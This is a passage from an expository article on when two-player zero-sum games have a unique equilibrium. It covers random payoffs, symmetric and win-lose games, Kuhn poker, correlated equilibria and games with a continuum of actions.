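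In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium is regular exactly when it is the only one. A regular equilibrium has no others close to it, and the set of equilibria is convex, so there can be no others at all. Conversely, a unique equilibrium passes the three checks. The absence of ties keeps the eigenvalues for unused actions away from zero, and the invertible bordered matrix makes the rest of the Jacobian invertible. Almost all zero-sum games having only regular equilibria is therefore equivalent to almost all of them having one equilibrium.

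This equivalence helps explain why a book about regularity became a standard reference for uniqueness. Van Damme first published the material as *Refinements of the Nash Equilibrium Concept* (1983) and later expanded it into *Stability and Perfection of Nash Equilibria*. The second chapter of the expanded book ends with an "almost all" theorem for games in general. In the third chapter, *Matrix and Bimatrix Games* (1991), van Damme examines whether the earlier results can be sharpened for two-player games, both zero-sum and general-sum.

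Van Damme's later handbook chapter contains the theorem that "almost all normal form games are regular", with Harsanyi's proof by Sard's theorem. For two-player zero-sum games, the chapter states that "all equilibria yield the same payoff" and that a strategy belongs to an equilibrium "if and only if it is a minmax strategy", meaning an optimal one. These zero-sum results establish the value and interchangeability, but neither they nor the general theorem implies generic uniqueness. The paper by Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley is the safer reference for generic uniqueness and gives a complete proof.

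### Random payoffs

The theorem implies that if the payoffs are drawn from a distribution with a joint density, the game has a unique equilibrium with probability one. The payoffs need not be independent or follow the same distribution. If they are independent, they don't even need densities. It is enough that no payoff takes any single value with positive probability, because the argument about one payoff at a time still works. Uniqueness can fail when the payoffs are dependent and have no joint density. For example, if two rows are always identical, the game will often have infinitely many equilibria, even if each payoff has a continuous distribution.

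Symmetric games need yet another argument because they form a measure-zero subset of the zero-sum games. A zero-sum game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and exchanging their roles exchanges their payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. The payoff matrix is then skew-symmetric, meaning that a(j, i) = −a(i, j), and the value is 0.

Brandl proves uniqueness for them with a short parity argument. If a symmetric game has several optimal strategies, one of them has an unused action that ties with the used ones. Let S be the set of used actions. The payoff table restricted to S is singular, because the strategy earns 0 against every action in S, and so is the table restricted to S plus the tying action. One of these two sets has an even number of actions. A skew-symmetric table of even size is singular only for a measure-zero set of payoffs, so a density gives such games probability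 zero. (Every skew-symmetric table of odd size is singular, which is why the argument needs the even one.)

Brandl then calculates how likely each support is. Besides uniqueness with probability one, the calculation requires a balance condition: the distribution of payoffs must stay the same when the sign of every payoff between any group of actions and the remaining actions is reversed. Independent normal payoffs with mean zero meet both conditions. Under these conditions, in a game with n actions, each set with an odd number of actions is the support of the optimal strategy with probability 2^−(n−1), and a set with an even number never is.

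With five actions there are 16 sets of odd size, each with probability 1/16:

| Actions used | Number of possible supports | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/16 |
| 3 | 10 | 10/16 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/16 |

The average number of actions used is 2.5, exactly half of the five available. The middle row can be checked by hand. For three given actions to form the support, they must beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Two of the eight possible outcomes of their three pairwise contests are cycles, so this has probability 1/4. Each of the other two actions must then lose on average to the resulting mixture. By the balance condition, each is as likely to lose as to win, which gives another factor of 1/4 and a total probability of 1/16. A single action is the whole support if it beats all four others, which also has probability 1/16.

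For the full support, Brandl uses the fact that a 5 × 5 skew-symmetric matrix is singular, so some non-zero vector yields 0 against every action. Its five entries can have 32 patterns of signs, which form 16 pairs because multiplying the vector by −1 gives another vector that yields 0 against every action. The balance condition makes the pairs equally likely. The vector can be rescaled into a mixed strategy only if all its entries have the same sign, which is true of one pair, so the equilibrium has full support with probability 1/16.

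No equally simple formula covers zero-sum games without the symmetry. In a 2 × 2 game with independent payoffs from one continuous distribution, both players mix only if both payoffs on one diagonal exceed both on the other. This holds for 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four payoffs, so the probability is 1/3, as Brandl notes for normal payoffs. Pure equilibria quickly become rare in larger games. A pure equilibrium requires a payoff that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, and in an m × n game one exists with probability m!·n!/(m + n − 1)!. This is 2/3 for 2 × 2 games, about 4% for 5 × 5 games and about one in 9,200 for 10 × 10 games.

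Players also use about half their actions in large games of this kind. Brandl cites 1987 simulations by William Faris and Robert Maier in which the number of actions in an optimal strategy roughly followed a binomial distribution, as if a fair coin toss decided whether to include each action. On that pattern, a player in a random 100 × 100 game would use between 40 and 60 actions about 96% of the time. In 2004, Johan Jonasson proved that if payoffs are drawn independently from one continuous distribution symmetric about 0, the optimal strategies are unique with probability one and the expected share of actions in use approaches one half as the game grows.

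### A mediator adds nothing

Almost every two-player zero-sum game also has only one correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player. Françoise Forges showed in 1990 that a zero-sum game has a unique correlated equilibrium exactly when it has a unique Nash equilibrium. Viossat derives the generic result by combining this with the theorem of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley.

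One direction is immediate, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. For the other, suppose the mediator recommends row i to player 1. Row i must be a best reply to player 1's resulting belief about player 2's column. Player 1 could ignore the mediator and play an optimal strategy, so every recommended row must earn at least v on average against the belief that comes with it. Player 2 could also ignore the mediator, so player 1's overall average is at most v. Every recommended row therefore earns exactly v against its belief, and no other row earns more.

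A distribution over columns that holds every row to at most v is an optimal strategy of player 2. If player 2 has only one optimal strategy, player 1's belief is therefore the same after every recommendation. Player 1 learns nothing about player 2's action from the recommendation, so the mediator is drawing the two players' actions independently. The same reasoning about player 2's beliefs shows that player 1's action must be drawn from player 1's unique optimal strategy.

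### When only one player's strategy is unique

The proof that uniqueness survives small changes depends on both players having a unique optimal strategy. Shapley and colleagues already remarked that the games in which player 1 alone has one do not form an open set. Viossat gives an example with three rows and two columns:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −ε | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | −1 |
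| **Bottom** | 0 | −1 |

At ε = 0 the value is 0. Top guarantees player 1 this payoff, while putting any probability on Middle or Bottom gives player 1 a negative expected payoff if player 2 goes right. Top is therefore player 1's only optimal strategy. Player 1's payoff is never above 0, so every strategy of player 2 is optimal.

Now let ε be positive, however small. Player 1 must play Top with probability 1/(1 + ε) and can divide the remaining ε/(1 + ε) between Middle and Bottom in any way. With ε = 0.01, Top has probability 0.990 and the other two rows share 0.0099. Player 1 now has infinitely many optimal strategies instead of one, and player 2 now has only one, which is to go left with probability 1/(1 + ε).

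At ε = 0, the game violates the no-ties condition. Middle and Bottom do worse than Top if player 2 ever goes right, but they tie with it if player 2 always goes left, which is also optimal. A tiny change in the payoffs can then bring both rows into use at once. So anyone relying on player 1's strategy being unique under measurement error has to check that player 2's is unique too.

Viossat proved that if a finite game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so does every game with nearly the same payoffs. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler had shown that the correlated equilibria of any finite game, with any number of players, correspond to one player's optimal strategies in an auxiliary zero-sum game. If uniqueness of one player's optimal strategy always survived small payoff changes, Viossat's result would follow directly. The example shows that it doesn't always survive, so Viossat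 had to use a different argument.

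## Games whose rules fix the payoffs

The uniqueness theorem assumes that each entry of the payoff table can vary independently, but the rules of a real game seldom allow this. Poker players win and lose whole antes and bets, a chess game ends in one of three ways, and two plans that lead to the same ending must have the same payoff. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, remarks that games in applications often take their payoffs from the integers or another structured set, which makes several equilibria possible. Whether "almost all" covers a particular game depends on which payoffs could change while the rules stay the same, and on whether almost all of the resulting tables have one equilibrium.

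### Games with several moves

Suppose player 1 can either stop and receive 1/2 or go on to play matching pennies. A complete plan for player 1 specifies which side of the coin to show after going on, even if the plan is to stop, so stopping appears twice in the payoff table.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop (otherwise heads)** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Stop (otherwise tails)** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
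| **Go on, heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Go on, tails** | −1 | 1 |

Matching pennies is worth 0, less than player 1 gets by stopping, so player 1 always stops and can split the probability between the first two rows in any way. Player 2 never gets to move, and can plan to play heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 without giving player 1 a reason to continue. The game has five endings, and after any small change to their payoffs, both players still have a range of optimal strategies.

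This is the sit-out game from the first section on one of its exceptional lines, where a and b are equal and positive. The rules put every game on that line because player 1 stops before player 2 acts. Moon constructs such games from any game by adding a column in which player 2 loses the same amount whatever player 1 does. If that amount is below the original game's value, player 1 has a region of optimal strategies.

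Although the game has infinitely many equilibria, all of them end with player 1 stopping. More generally, David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that for almost all payoffs at the endings, the equilibria of a game with several moves produce only finitely many probability distributions over endings, even if there are infinitely many equilibria.

Mas-Colell, in *Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Payoffs for Bimatrix Games*, objected that the payoffs at a game's endings can't usually vary independently either. For example, two different sequences of chess moves can both end in a draw, which is worth the same in both cases. Govindan and McLennan (2001), in *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms*, therefore studied game forms, which specify the result of every combination of plans but not how much each player values each result. They asked whether there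 are finitely many equilibrium distributions over results for almost all valuations, and found a counterexample with three players and six results.

For two players the question stayed open until Kukushkin, Litan and Marhuenda (2007), in *On the generic finiteness of equilibrium outcome distributions in bimatrix game forms*, found a counterexample with four results, a, b, c and d:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
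|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | c | a | b | b |
| **Row 2** | d | a | a | b |
| **Row 3** | c | d | b | c |

Suppose player 1 values results a and c at 1, and b and d at 0. Player 2 values a and c at 2, b at 1, and d at 0. In one family of equilibria, player 1 plays each row with probability 1/3. Player 2 plays columns 2 and 4 with probability t each and columns 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 − t each, where t can be anything between 0 and 1/2. Result a then has probability 1/6 + t/3, so the equilibria produce a continuum of distributions over results. Small changes to the valuations don't remove the continuum.

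### Why zero-sum games have one distribution over endings

The players in that example don't have opposed interests. For two-player zero-sum game forms, Govindan and McLennan proved in an unpublished 1998 manuscript that almost all valuations give finitely many equilibrium distributions. Litan and Marhuenda gave another proof, using elementary linear algebra, in *Determinacy of equilibrium outcome distributions for zero sum and common utility games* (2012).

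If a zero-sum game has only finitely many equilibrium distributions over endings, it has exactly one. The set of equilibria is convex, so every point on the line segment between two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and the probability of each ending changes continuously along the segment. If two equilibria gave an ending different probabilities, the equilibria between them would give it every probability in between, and there would be infinitely many distributions. *Generic finiteness of equilibrium distributions for bimatrix outcome game forms* (Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter, 2018) uses a version of this argument.

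A short calculation shows why opposed interests matter. Suppose player 2 has two optimal strategies, y and y′, and let z be their difference. The entries of z add up to zero. Every row used by some optimal strategy of player 1 earns the value v against both y and y′, so it earns 0 against z. Suppose the payoff at one ending, E, then rises by a small amount h. For almost all payoffs at the endings, z can shift by about h·w, for some vector w, so that its entries still add up to zero and those rows still earn 0 against it.

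For each row, the change has two parts, which must cancel:

- h times the difference between y and y′ in how likely the row is to reach E
- h times what the row earns against w

We average both parts over the rows, using an optimal strategy x of player 1 as the weights. Since x earns v against every column in use, and the entries of w add up to zero, the second part averages to zero. The first part therefore also averages to zero, so E is equally likely under y and y′. The same argument works for player 1. In a general-sum game, x equalises player 2's payoffs across the columns while z concerns player 1's payoffs, so the second part need not average to zero.

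In two-player zero-sum games with several moves, generic uniqueness applies to how often each ending occurs. For almost all payoffs at the endings, an observer can predict these frequencies, but not what the players would have done at points that play never reaches.

### Two-player Kuhn poker

Even this weaker prediction fails in one of the best-known small games, which Kuhn introduced in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). Each player antes one unit and draws one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 either passes or bets one unit. A player who faces a bet can call it by betting one unit as well, or pass and lose the ante. If player 1 passes, player 2 can pass or bet, and player 1 then responds to any bet. When both have bet or both have passed, the higher card wins.

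The game has six possible deals, and each deal has five possible courses of play, which gives 30 endings. Player 1 has 27 plans and player 2 has 64, so the payoff table has 1,728 entries, which all depend on the payoffs at those 30 endings.

Most plans are plainly bad. Nobody should call a bet with card 1 or fold card 3. With card 2, player 1 may as well pass first and player 2 may as well pass after a pass. Kuhn shows that no optimal strategy uses any of the plans that this removes. Five probabilities remain:

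| Symbol | Choice | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|
| α | Player 1 bets with card 1, a bluff | γ/3 |
| β | Player 1 passes with card 2, then calls a bet | γ/3 + 1/3 |
| γ | Player 1 bets with card 3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Player 2 bets with card 1 after a pass, a bluff | 1/3 |
| η | Player 2 calls a bet with card 2 | 1/3 |

Averaging over the six deals gives player 1's expected payoff:

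[α − β + η(γ − 3α) + ξ(3β − γ − 1)] / 6.

Player 1 can make both round brackets zero by choosing α = γ/3 and β = γ/3 + 1/3. Player 2's choices then make no difference, and the payoff is (α − β)/6 = −1/18. For player 2, it helps to write the same expression as

[−ξ + α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ)] / 6.

When ξ = η = 1/3, all three brackets are zero, so the payoff is again −1/18 whatever player 1 does. The value of the game is therefore −1/18. Kuhn gives this figure, and Miao (2014) repeats it in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*. Kuhn attributes player 1's average loss to having to act first.

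Player 1 can choose any γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, player 1 never opens with a bet and calls with card 2 a third of the time. At γ = 1, player 1 always bets card 3, bluffs with card 1 a third of the time and calls with card 2 two thirds of the time. Player 1 opens with a bet in 4γ/9 of all hands, which ranges from 0 to 44% under optimal play. The choice of γ does not affect either player's expected payoff. In the three-player version, however, one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other within a family of equilibria, as Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) show in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*.

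The free choice comes from the size of the bet. Player 2 has two probabilities with which to keep player 1 indifferent about three choices, and in general two numbers can't satisfy three equations. Here η = 1/3 and ξ = 1/3 settle the first two, and the third, η = ξ, happens to hold as well. It holds only when the bet equals the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other bets, and with an ante of 1 the formulas give these results:

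| Bet | α | β | γ | ξ | η | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 3/5 | −1/60 |
| 1 | γ/3 | γ/3 + 1/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| 3/2 | 0 | 1/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1/7 to 3/7 | −1/28 |

If the bet is smaller than the ante, player 1 always bets card 3 (γ = 1). If it is larger than the ante but less than twice the ante, player 1 never opens with a bet (γ = 0). The jump occurs when the bet equals the ante, which is a natural choice for the rules of a card game but makes this game exceptional.

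With a bet of 3/2, player 2 has some freedom instead. Player 1 never opens with a bet, so player 2 never has to decide whether to call one with card 2, and η can take any value in a range. The choice of η doesn't affect how often any ending occurs, and changing the bet slightly doesn't remove this freedom.

Both tables give behaviour strategies, which assign a probability to each choice at each decision point. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each complete plan, and many mixed strategies can produce the same behaviour strategy. For example, player 2 can bluff with card 1 in one plan and call with card 2 in another, each with probability 1/3, or do both in a single plan with probability 1/3. Player 2 never holds both cards at once, so these two mixed strategies produce the same probabilities of play.

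After Kuhn removes the dominated plans, player 1 has eight left and player 2 has four. By the dimension formula, player 1's optimal mixed strategies form a five-dimensional set, and player 2's form a one-dimensional set. In terms of behaviour, player 1's set reduces to the one-parameter family above, and player 2's reduces to a single strategy.

The three earlier checks therefore fail for Kuhn poker even with a bet of 1/2, where Kuhn found that both players have a unique optimal way of playing. A better test for a game with several moves is to add up the probabilities of all the plans that allow a given sequence of moves, then find the largest and smallest values of that total over the optimal strategies. When the bet equals the ante, the total ranges from 0 to 1 for player 1's opening bet with card 3, but is always 1/3 for player 2's call with card 2.

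Kuhn's simplified version of real poker had many solutions, although he had not designed it with its solutions in mind. He remarked on the contrast with the density theorem.

### Win-lose games

A game with fixed payoffs can also have a unique equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, every win is worth 1 and every loss −1, so many entries in the payoff table are equal. Even so, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign with probability 1/3, according to MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors*.

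Rock-paper-scissors is a tournament game, a symmetric zero-sum game in which one of any two different actions beats the other by one point. David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan proved in 1992 that every tournament game has exactly one optimal strategy. *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton, 1997) extended the result to symmetric games in which every payoff between two different actions is an odd integer, so wins in the same game can be worth 1, 3 or 5 points. *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Le Breton, 2005) extended it further to payoffs that meet a more general condition on their remainders after division.

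Brandl's parity argument in the previous section gives half of the reason. If a symmetric game has several optimal strategies, the payoff table restricted to some even number of actions is singular. This has probability zero when payoffs are random and is impossible when the payoffs between different actions are odd integers.

The proof uses the determinant of a table with k rows and k columns, where k is even. The determinant is a sum, with plus and minus signs, of products that take one entry from each row and each column. Any product that includes a diagonal entry is zero, because an action scores 0 against itself. The other products have only odd factors, so they are odd. There is 1 such product when k = 2, there are 9 when k = 4 and 265 when k = 6, and the number is odd for every even k. A sum of an odd number of odd numbers is odd, so the determinant cannot be zero.

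The single optimal strategy must also use an odd number of actions, because the table restricted to those actions is singular. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) proves both facts for games of this type. Some children add a fourth sign, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. With four signs, at least one must go unused. Here it is rock, which loses to two of the other three signs. Paper, scissors and the well beat one another in a cycle, so each has probability 1/3.

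The proof requires symmetry as well as odd payoffs. If heads is listed twice for player 1 in matching pennies, every payoff is still 1 or −1, but the game has infinitely many equilibria.

Draws between different actions can also destroy uniqueness. Suppose that paper no longer beats rock, and the two draw:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
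| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If rock and paper tie, any strategy that never shows scissors and shows rock at least half the time is optimal. The 2 × 2 table for rock and paper then contains only zeros, so it is singular, which odd payoffs between different moves would prevent in a table of even size. If paper beats rock by 0.01 instead, the only optimal strategy is to show rock and paper just under half the time each and scissors about once in 200 rounds. If rock beats paper by 0.01, the only optimal strategy is to always show rock.

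A game can have more than one optimal strategy even when no action is a worse version of another. Let A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A, with draws between A and C and between B and D. An even mixture of A and C is optimal, as is an even mixture of B and D, so every mixture of these two strategies is optimal too.

### Recognising a non-generic game

- Look for a move that ends the game, or fixes the payoff, before the opponent's choice can matter. It gives a row or column with the same payoff throughout, and often leaves the opponent free to plan anything within a range.
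- Check whether two plans differ only at decision points that one of the player's own earlier moves rules out. The table then has identical rows or columns, and only behaviour or the distribution over endings can be unique.
- Look for stakes that are equal by convention, such as a bet equal to the ante or a payment of exactly zero. Solve the game again with one of them slightly higher and slightly lower. If the optimal strategies jump, the original game is probably an exception.
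- Be suspicious of draws, and of payoffs that take only a few different values. A symmetric game in which all payoffs between different actions are odd integers is safe.
- If any of these warnings applies, test the game itself, because neither the theorem nor the warning settles whether it has one equilibrium.

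## Zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies

A firm that sets a price, or a candidate who picks a position on a left–right scale, chooses from a continuum of actions. Common statements of generic uniqueness can seem to cover such games. Bailey writes that in the two-player zero-sum case "almost every game in a compact space yields a unique Nash equilibrium", citing van Damme's book. A set of numbers or points is compact if it is closed and bounded, which is true of the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints and also of the simplex of mixed strategies in a finite game. Bailey probably means the simplex, since the book deals with finite games and "compact" contrasts them with the games in Bailey's own theorems, where strategies can be arbitrarily large.

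On that reading, the sentence restates the finite theorem. A similar result holds when the actions themselves form an interval, but it needs a different proof and a different definition of "almost every".

### When an equilibrium exists

With a continuum of actions, a mixed strategy is any probability distribution over them, including one that gives no single action positive probability. Irving Glicksberg proved the basic existence theorem in the early 1950s. In the version that Peng and Peng (2026) state in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, a game with any finite number of players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if every action set is compact and Hausdorff and every payoff function is continuous. Hausdorff is a technical condition that every set of numbers meets. For two-player zero-sum games, *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and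 Learning Nash Equilibria* (2016) gives a version in which the game has a value even if the payoff jumps, provided that it is semicontinuous, which roughly means that all the jumps go the same way.

Without such a condition, a game may have no value. In an example from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game on the unit square*, each player names a number from 0 to 1. The higher number wins one unit, except that 1 loses to every other number. Whatever mixed strategy player 1 uses, player 2 can name a number just below 1 that wins almost every time. Player 1 therefore can't guarantee more than −1, and by the same reasoning player 2 can't hold player 1 to less than 1.

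The same thing can happen if the action sets are not compact. Shapley and colleagues let each player name a positive whole number, i for player 1 and j for player 2, and player 1 receives (i − j)/(1 + |i − j|). Against any mixed strategy, a large enough number wins nearly one unit on average. If the payoff is instead i − j, either player can name 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The average of these numbers is infinite, so the player's average gain is infinite against any number the opponent names.

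If the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, both players have optimal strategies. These strategies are interchangeable, and a game has either one equilibrium or a continuum of them, for the same reasons as in finite games.

### Most continuous games have one equilibrium

In *Most of the two-person zero-sum games have unique solution*, Kenderov and Ribarska (1988) proved that for a large class of compact action spaces, most zero-sum games have exactly one equilibrium. In *The set of games on the unit square with unique solution*, Dyubin (1969) had studied the case where each player chooses a number from 0 to 1.

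"Most" is used in the sense of Baire category, so a property holds for most games if the games that have it form a residual set. The distance between two games is the largest difference between their payoffs at any pair of actions. A set of games is residual if it contains the intersection of a sequence of open, dense sets, and its complement is then of the first category. René Baire proved in 1899 that a residual set in a complete space is dense, and the space of continuous payoff functions is complete.

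For games on the unit square, a short argument shows that the games with one equilibrium are dense. Given any continuous payoff u(x, y), suppose player 1 also receives a bonus of t·xᵏ for choosing x. The bonus changes what each of player 1's mixed strategies guarantees by t times that strategy's average of xᵏ, so the guarantee is a straight line in t whose slope is that average. The value of the game is the highest of these lines at each t, so it is a convex function of t and has at most countably many kinks. Away from the kinks, all the lines that reach the value at t have the same slope. So for all but countably many values of t, player 1's optimal strategies all have the same average of xᵏ.

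We now add such a bonus for player 1 for every power k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, choosing each size at random between 0 and e/2ᵏ. With probability one, all of player 1's optimal strategies give every power of x the same average. These averages determine a distribution on the interval, so player 1 has only one optimal strategy. Similar terms in y make player 2's optimal strategy unique. The added terms change no payoff by more than 2e, and e can be as small as we like.

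For each positive whole number n, consider the set of games in which any two optimal strategies of the same player are less than 1/n apart. The distance between two strategies is the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. This set is dense because it contains every game with one equilibrium. It is also open. If a sequence of games outside the set converges, each game has two optimal strategies of the same player at least 1/n apart. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs converges to two optimal strategies of the limit game that are also at least 1/n apart, so the limit game is outside the set too. The games with one equilibrium are exactly those that belong to the set for every n, so they form a residual set.

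The argument works for any compact metric action sets, with a suitable sequence of continuous functions in place of the powers. The same argument, with a bonus for each row and each column of a payoff table, gives another proof of the finite theorem.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, typical continuous games on the unit square, in the sense of a residual set, have a unique solution in which no number has positive probability and each player's support is a closed set with no intervals, no isolated points and total length zero. The best-known example of such a set is the Cantor set, which remains after one deletes the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Players can avoid these complicated strategies by using the approximate equilibria that Peng and Peng construct, which use finitely many actions with rational probabilities.

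### Why category replaces measure

Measure zero cannot be used for games with a continuum of actions, because spaces of functions have no equivalent of volume. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke explain why in *Prevalence*. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, any ball contains infinitely many separate balls with a quarter of its radius. If moving a ball does not change its volume and the large ball has finite volume, then the small balls have equal volumes with a finite sum, so each has volume zero. Countably many balls of this size cover the space of continuous functions, so the whole space would also have volume zero.

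Category can be used in such spaces but has no connection with probability. Hunt and colleagues consider the numbers between 0 and 1 in which, for infinitely many n, the n binary digits after the nth are all zeros and some later digit is not. They show that these numbers form a residual set, so they are most numbers in the sense of category, although a number drawn by tossing a coin for each digit has probability zero of being one of them.

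Hunt and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute for measure zero. A Borel set is "shy" if some random perturbation, confined to a compact set, moves any given starting point out of it with probability one. Any subset of a shy Borel set is also shy. A property is prevalent if the exceptions to it form a shy set. The random bonuses above are such a perturbation, since they produce a game with one equilibrium whatever the original payoffs were. So uniqueness is prevalent as well as residual among continuous games on the unit square.

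Prevalence doesn't guarantee that every reasonable random model produces a single equilibrium with probability one. In a finite game, a joint density for the payoffs is enough, but a function space has no equivalent of volume with which to define a density, so each model needs its own argument. The argument above applies if the payoffs include random bonuses like those described there, independent of everything else.

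The games people write down can also be exceptional in both senses. *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) cites Melvin Dresher's result that if the payoff is a polynomial in x and y, both players have optimal strategies that use finitely many actions. Polynomials can approximate any continuous payoff arbitrarily closely, but they form a set of the first category. A property of most continuous games, such as Cantor-like supports, may therefore hold for no polynomial game.

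### Unique but fragile equilibria

In finite games, a unique equilibrium remains unique after a small enough change to the payoffs. With infinitely many actions it may not, as in this version of an example by Shapley and colleagues. Player 1 secretly picks a positive whole number. Player 2 can pass, and no money changes hands, or guess a number j. A guess costs 1/2ʲ, and a correct guess wins one unit.

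To keep every guess from being profitable on average, player 1 must pick each j with probability at most 1/2ʲ. These limits add up to one, so each probability must equal its limit. Player 2's only optimal strategy is to always pass. If player 2 sometimes guessed, the average cost of guessing would be positive, and an optimal strategy would have to win back at least that much on average whichever number player 1 picked. Every number would then need at least some fixed positive probability of being guessed, which is impossible with infinitely many numbers.

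Now suppose that player 2 receives 0.01 for passing. Player 1 loses 0.01 in any case, so it can pick each j with probability up to 1/2ʲ + 0.01 without losing more. For example, player 1 can stop picking 1 and spread the probability of one half evenly over fifty other numbers. If the payment is smaller, player 1 needs to spread that probability over more numbers. So an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs destroys uniqueness and allows optimal strategies far from the original one.

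The original game also fails the test for finite games, even though its equilibrium is unique. Player 1 uses infinitely many actions and player 2 only one, and against player 1's optimal strategy, every guess gives player 2 the same payoff as passing.

Compact action sets prevent the large jump, but a small change in payoffs can still destroy uniqueness. In another example that Shapley and colleagues mention, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1, and player 1 receives y² − xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If player 1 used a strategy with a positive average m, player 2 could choose y = m/2 and hold player 1's average payoff to −m²/4. Player 2 must choose 0, because any other strategy would give player 1 a positive average payoff at x = 0. But if player 1 also receives e·y, for a small e > 0, every x from 0 to e is optimal.

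All these optimal strategies are within e of the original one. Similarly, if a continuous game with compact action sets has only one equilibrium, small payoff changes can create more equilibria, but only close to the original one. A prediction based on the original game is therefore still approximately right.

A grid version of a continuous game can fail the finite test even when the continuous game has only one equilibrium. This happens in the same example, y² − xy, if both players may choose only multiples of a step h, because every strategy of player 1 with an average of at most h is then optimal. It is better to solve the game on several grids and see whether the range of optimal strategies shrinks towards a point as the grid becomes finer. If it doesn't, the continuous game has more than one equilibrium. If it does, the evidence for a single equilibrium is weaker, since a grid can leave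 out some of the optimal actions.

### Strictly curved payoffs

Some shapes of payoff function guarantee that a player has a unique optimal strategy in every such game, not just in most. Bohnenblust and colleagues studied payoffs that are convex in y, the choice of player 2, who tries to minimize the payoff. A function is strictly convex if its value at the average of two different points is always less than the average of its values at those points. If the payoff is strictly convex in y for every choice x of player 1, and the usual continuity and compactness conditions hold, player 2 has a unique optimal strategy, which is pure.

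To see why, suppose that player 2 had an optimal strategy that mixed different actions. Always choosing the average of those actions would lower the payoff against every x, and by compactness it would lower it by at least some fixed positive amount. Player 2 could then hold player 1 to less than the value, which is impossible. So every optimal strategy is pure. If there were two, tossing a coin to choose between them would also be optimal but not pure, so there is only one.

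By symmetry, player 1 has a unique optimal strategy, also pure, if the payoff is strictly concave in x. A game with both properties therefore has exactly one equilibrium. For example, let both players choose numbers from 0 to 1, and let player 1 receive

u(x, y) = 2xy − x² + y² − y.

The payoff is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, because the coefficient of x² is negative and that of y² is positive. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives x = y and x + y = 1/2, so both players choose 1/4 and the value is −1/8. Since u(x, 1/4) = −1/8 − (x − 1/4)² and u(1/4, y) = −1/8 + (y − 1/4)², each player does strictly worse if they alone move away from 1/4.

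When player 2's payment to player 1 is strictly convex in player 2's action, only player 2 is guaranteed a unique optimal strategy. Suppose player 1 hides at a point x on a road one mile long, and player 2 waits at a point y and pays player 1 the square of the distance between them. This payment is strictly convex in y, so player 2 has one optimal strategy, waiting in the middle. It is also convex in x, so player 1 hides at each end with probability one half. The value is 1/4. Bohnenblust and colleagues show that if player 2's actions form a convex set of dimension n, player 1 always has an optimal strategy that uses at most n + 1 actions, or two in this game. Player 1's optimal strategy also happens to be unique here.

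If player 1's payoff is the distance itself, it is convex in y but no longer strictly convex. Player 1 still chooses each end with probability 1/2, and the value is 1/2. But any strategy of player 2 whose average position is the middle of the road is now optimal, including player 1's strategy. If the payoff is the distance raised to any power above 1, it is strictly convex again, and the middle is player 2's only optimal strategy.

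### Local equilibria of smooth games

Many payoff functions are smooth but have several peaks and valleys. For these, the easiest equilibrium to find is a local one, a pair of actions from which neither player gains by a small move. Mazumdar and Ratliff (2020), in *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria*, proved that in an open, dense set of smooth zero-sum games, every local equilibrium is strict and isolated. Strict means that any small move by one player makes that player worse off, and isolated means that no other local equilibrium is nearby. Each one also persists under small smooth changes to the payoff, moving only slightly.

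The proof is essentially a count of equations. If the two players choose m numbers between them, a local equilibrium has to satisfy m equations, one for each derivative that must be zero. At a degenerate equilibrium, a determinant of second derivatives must also be zero. That gives m + 1 equations in m unknowns, which have no solution for a typical function.

Mazumdar and Ratliff prove that the non-exceptional games contain an open, dense set. They describe the exceptional games as a set of measure zero, but this does not follow from openness and density alone.

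An isolated equilibrium need not be the only one. Let player 1 receive

−(x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)² + 0.1x + 0.1y,

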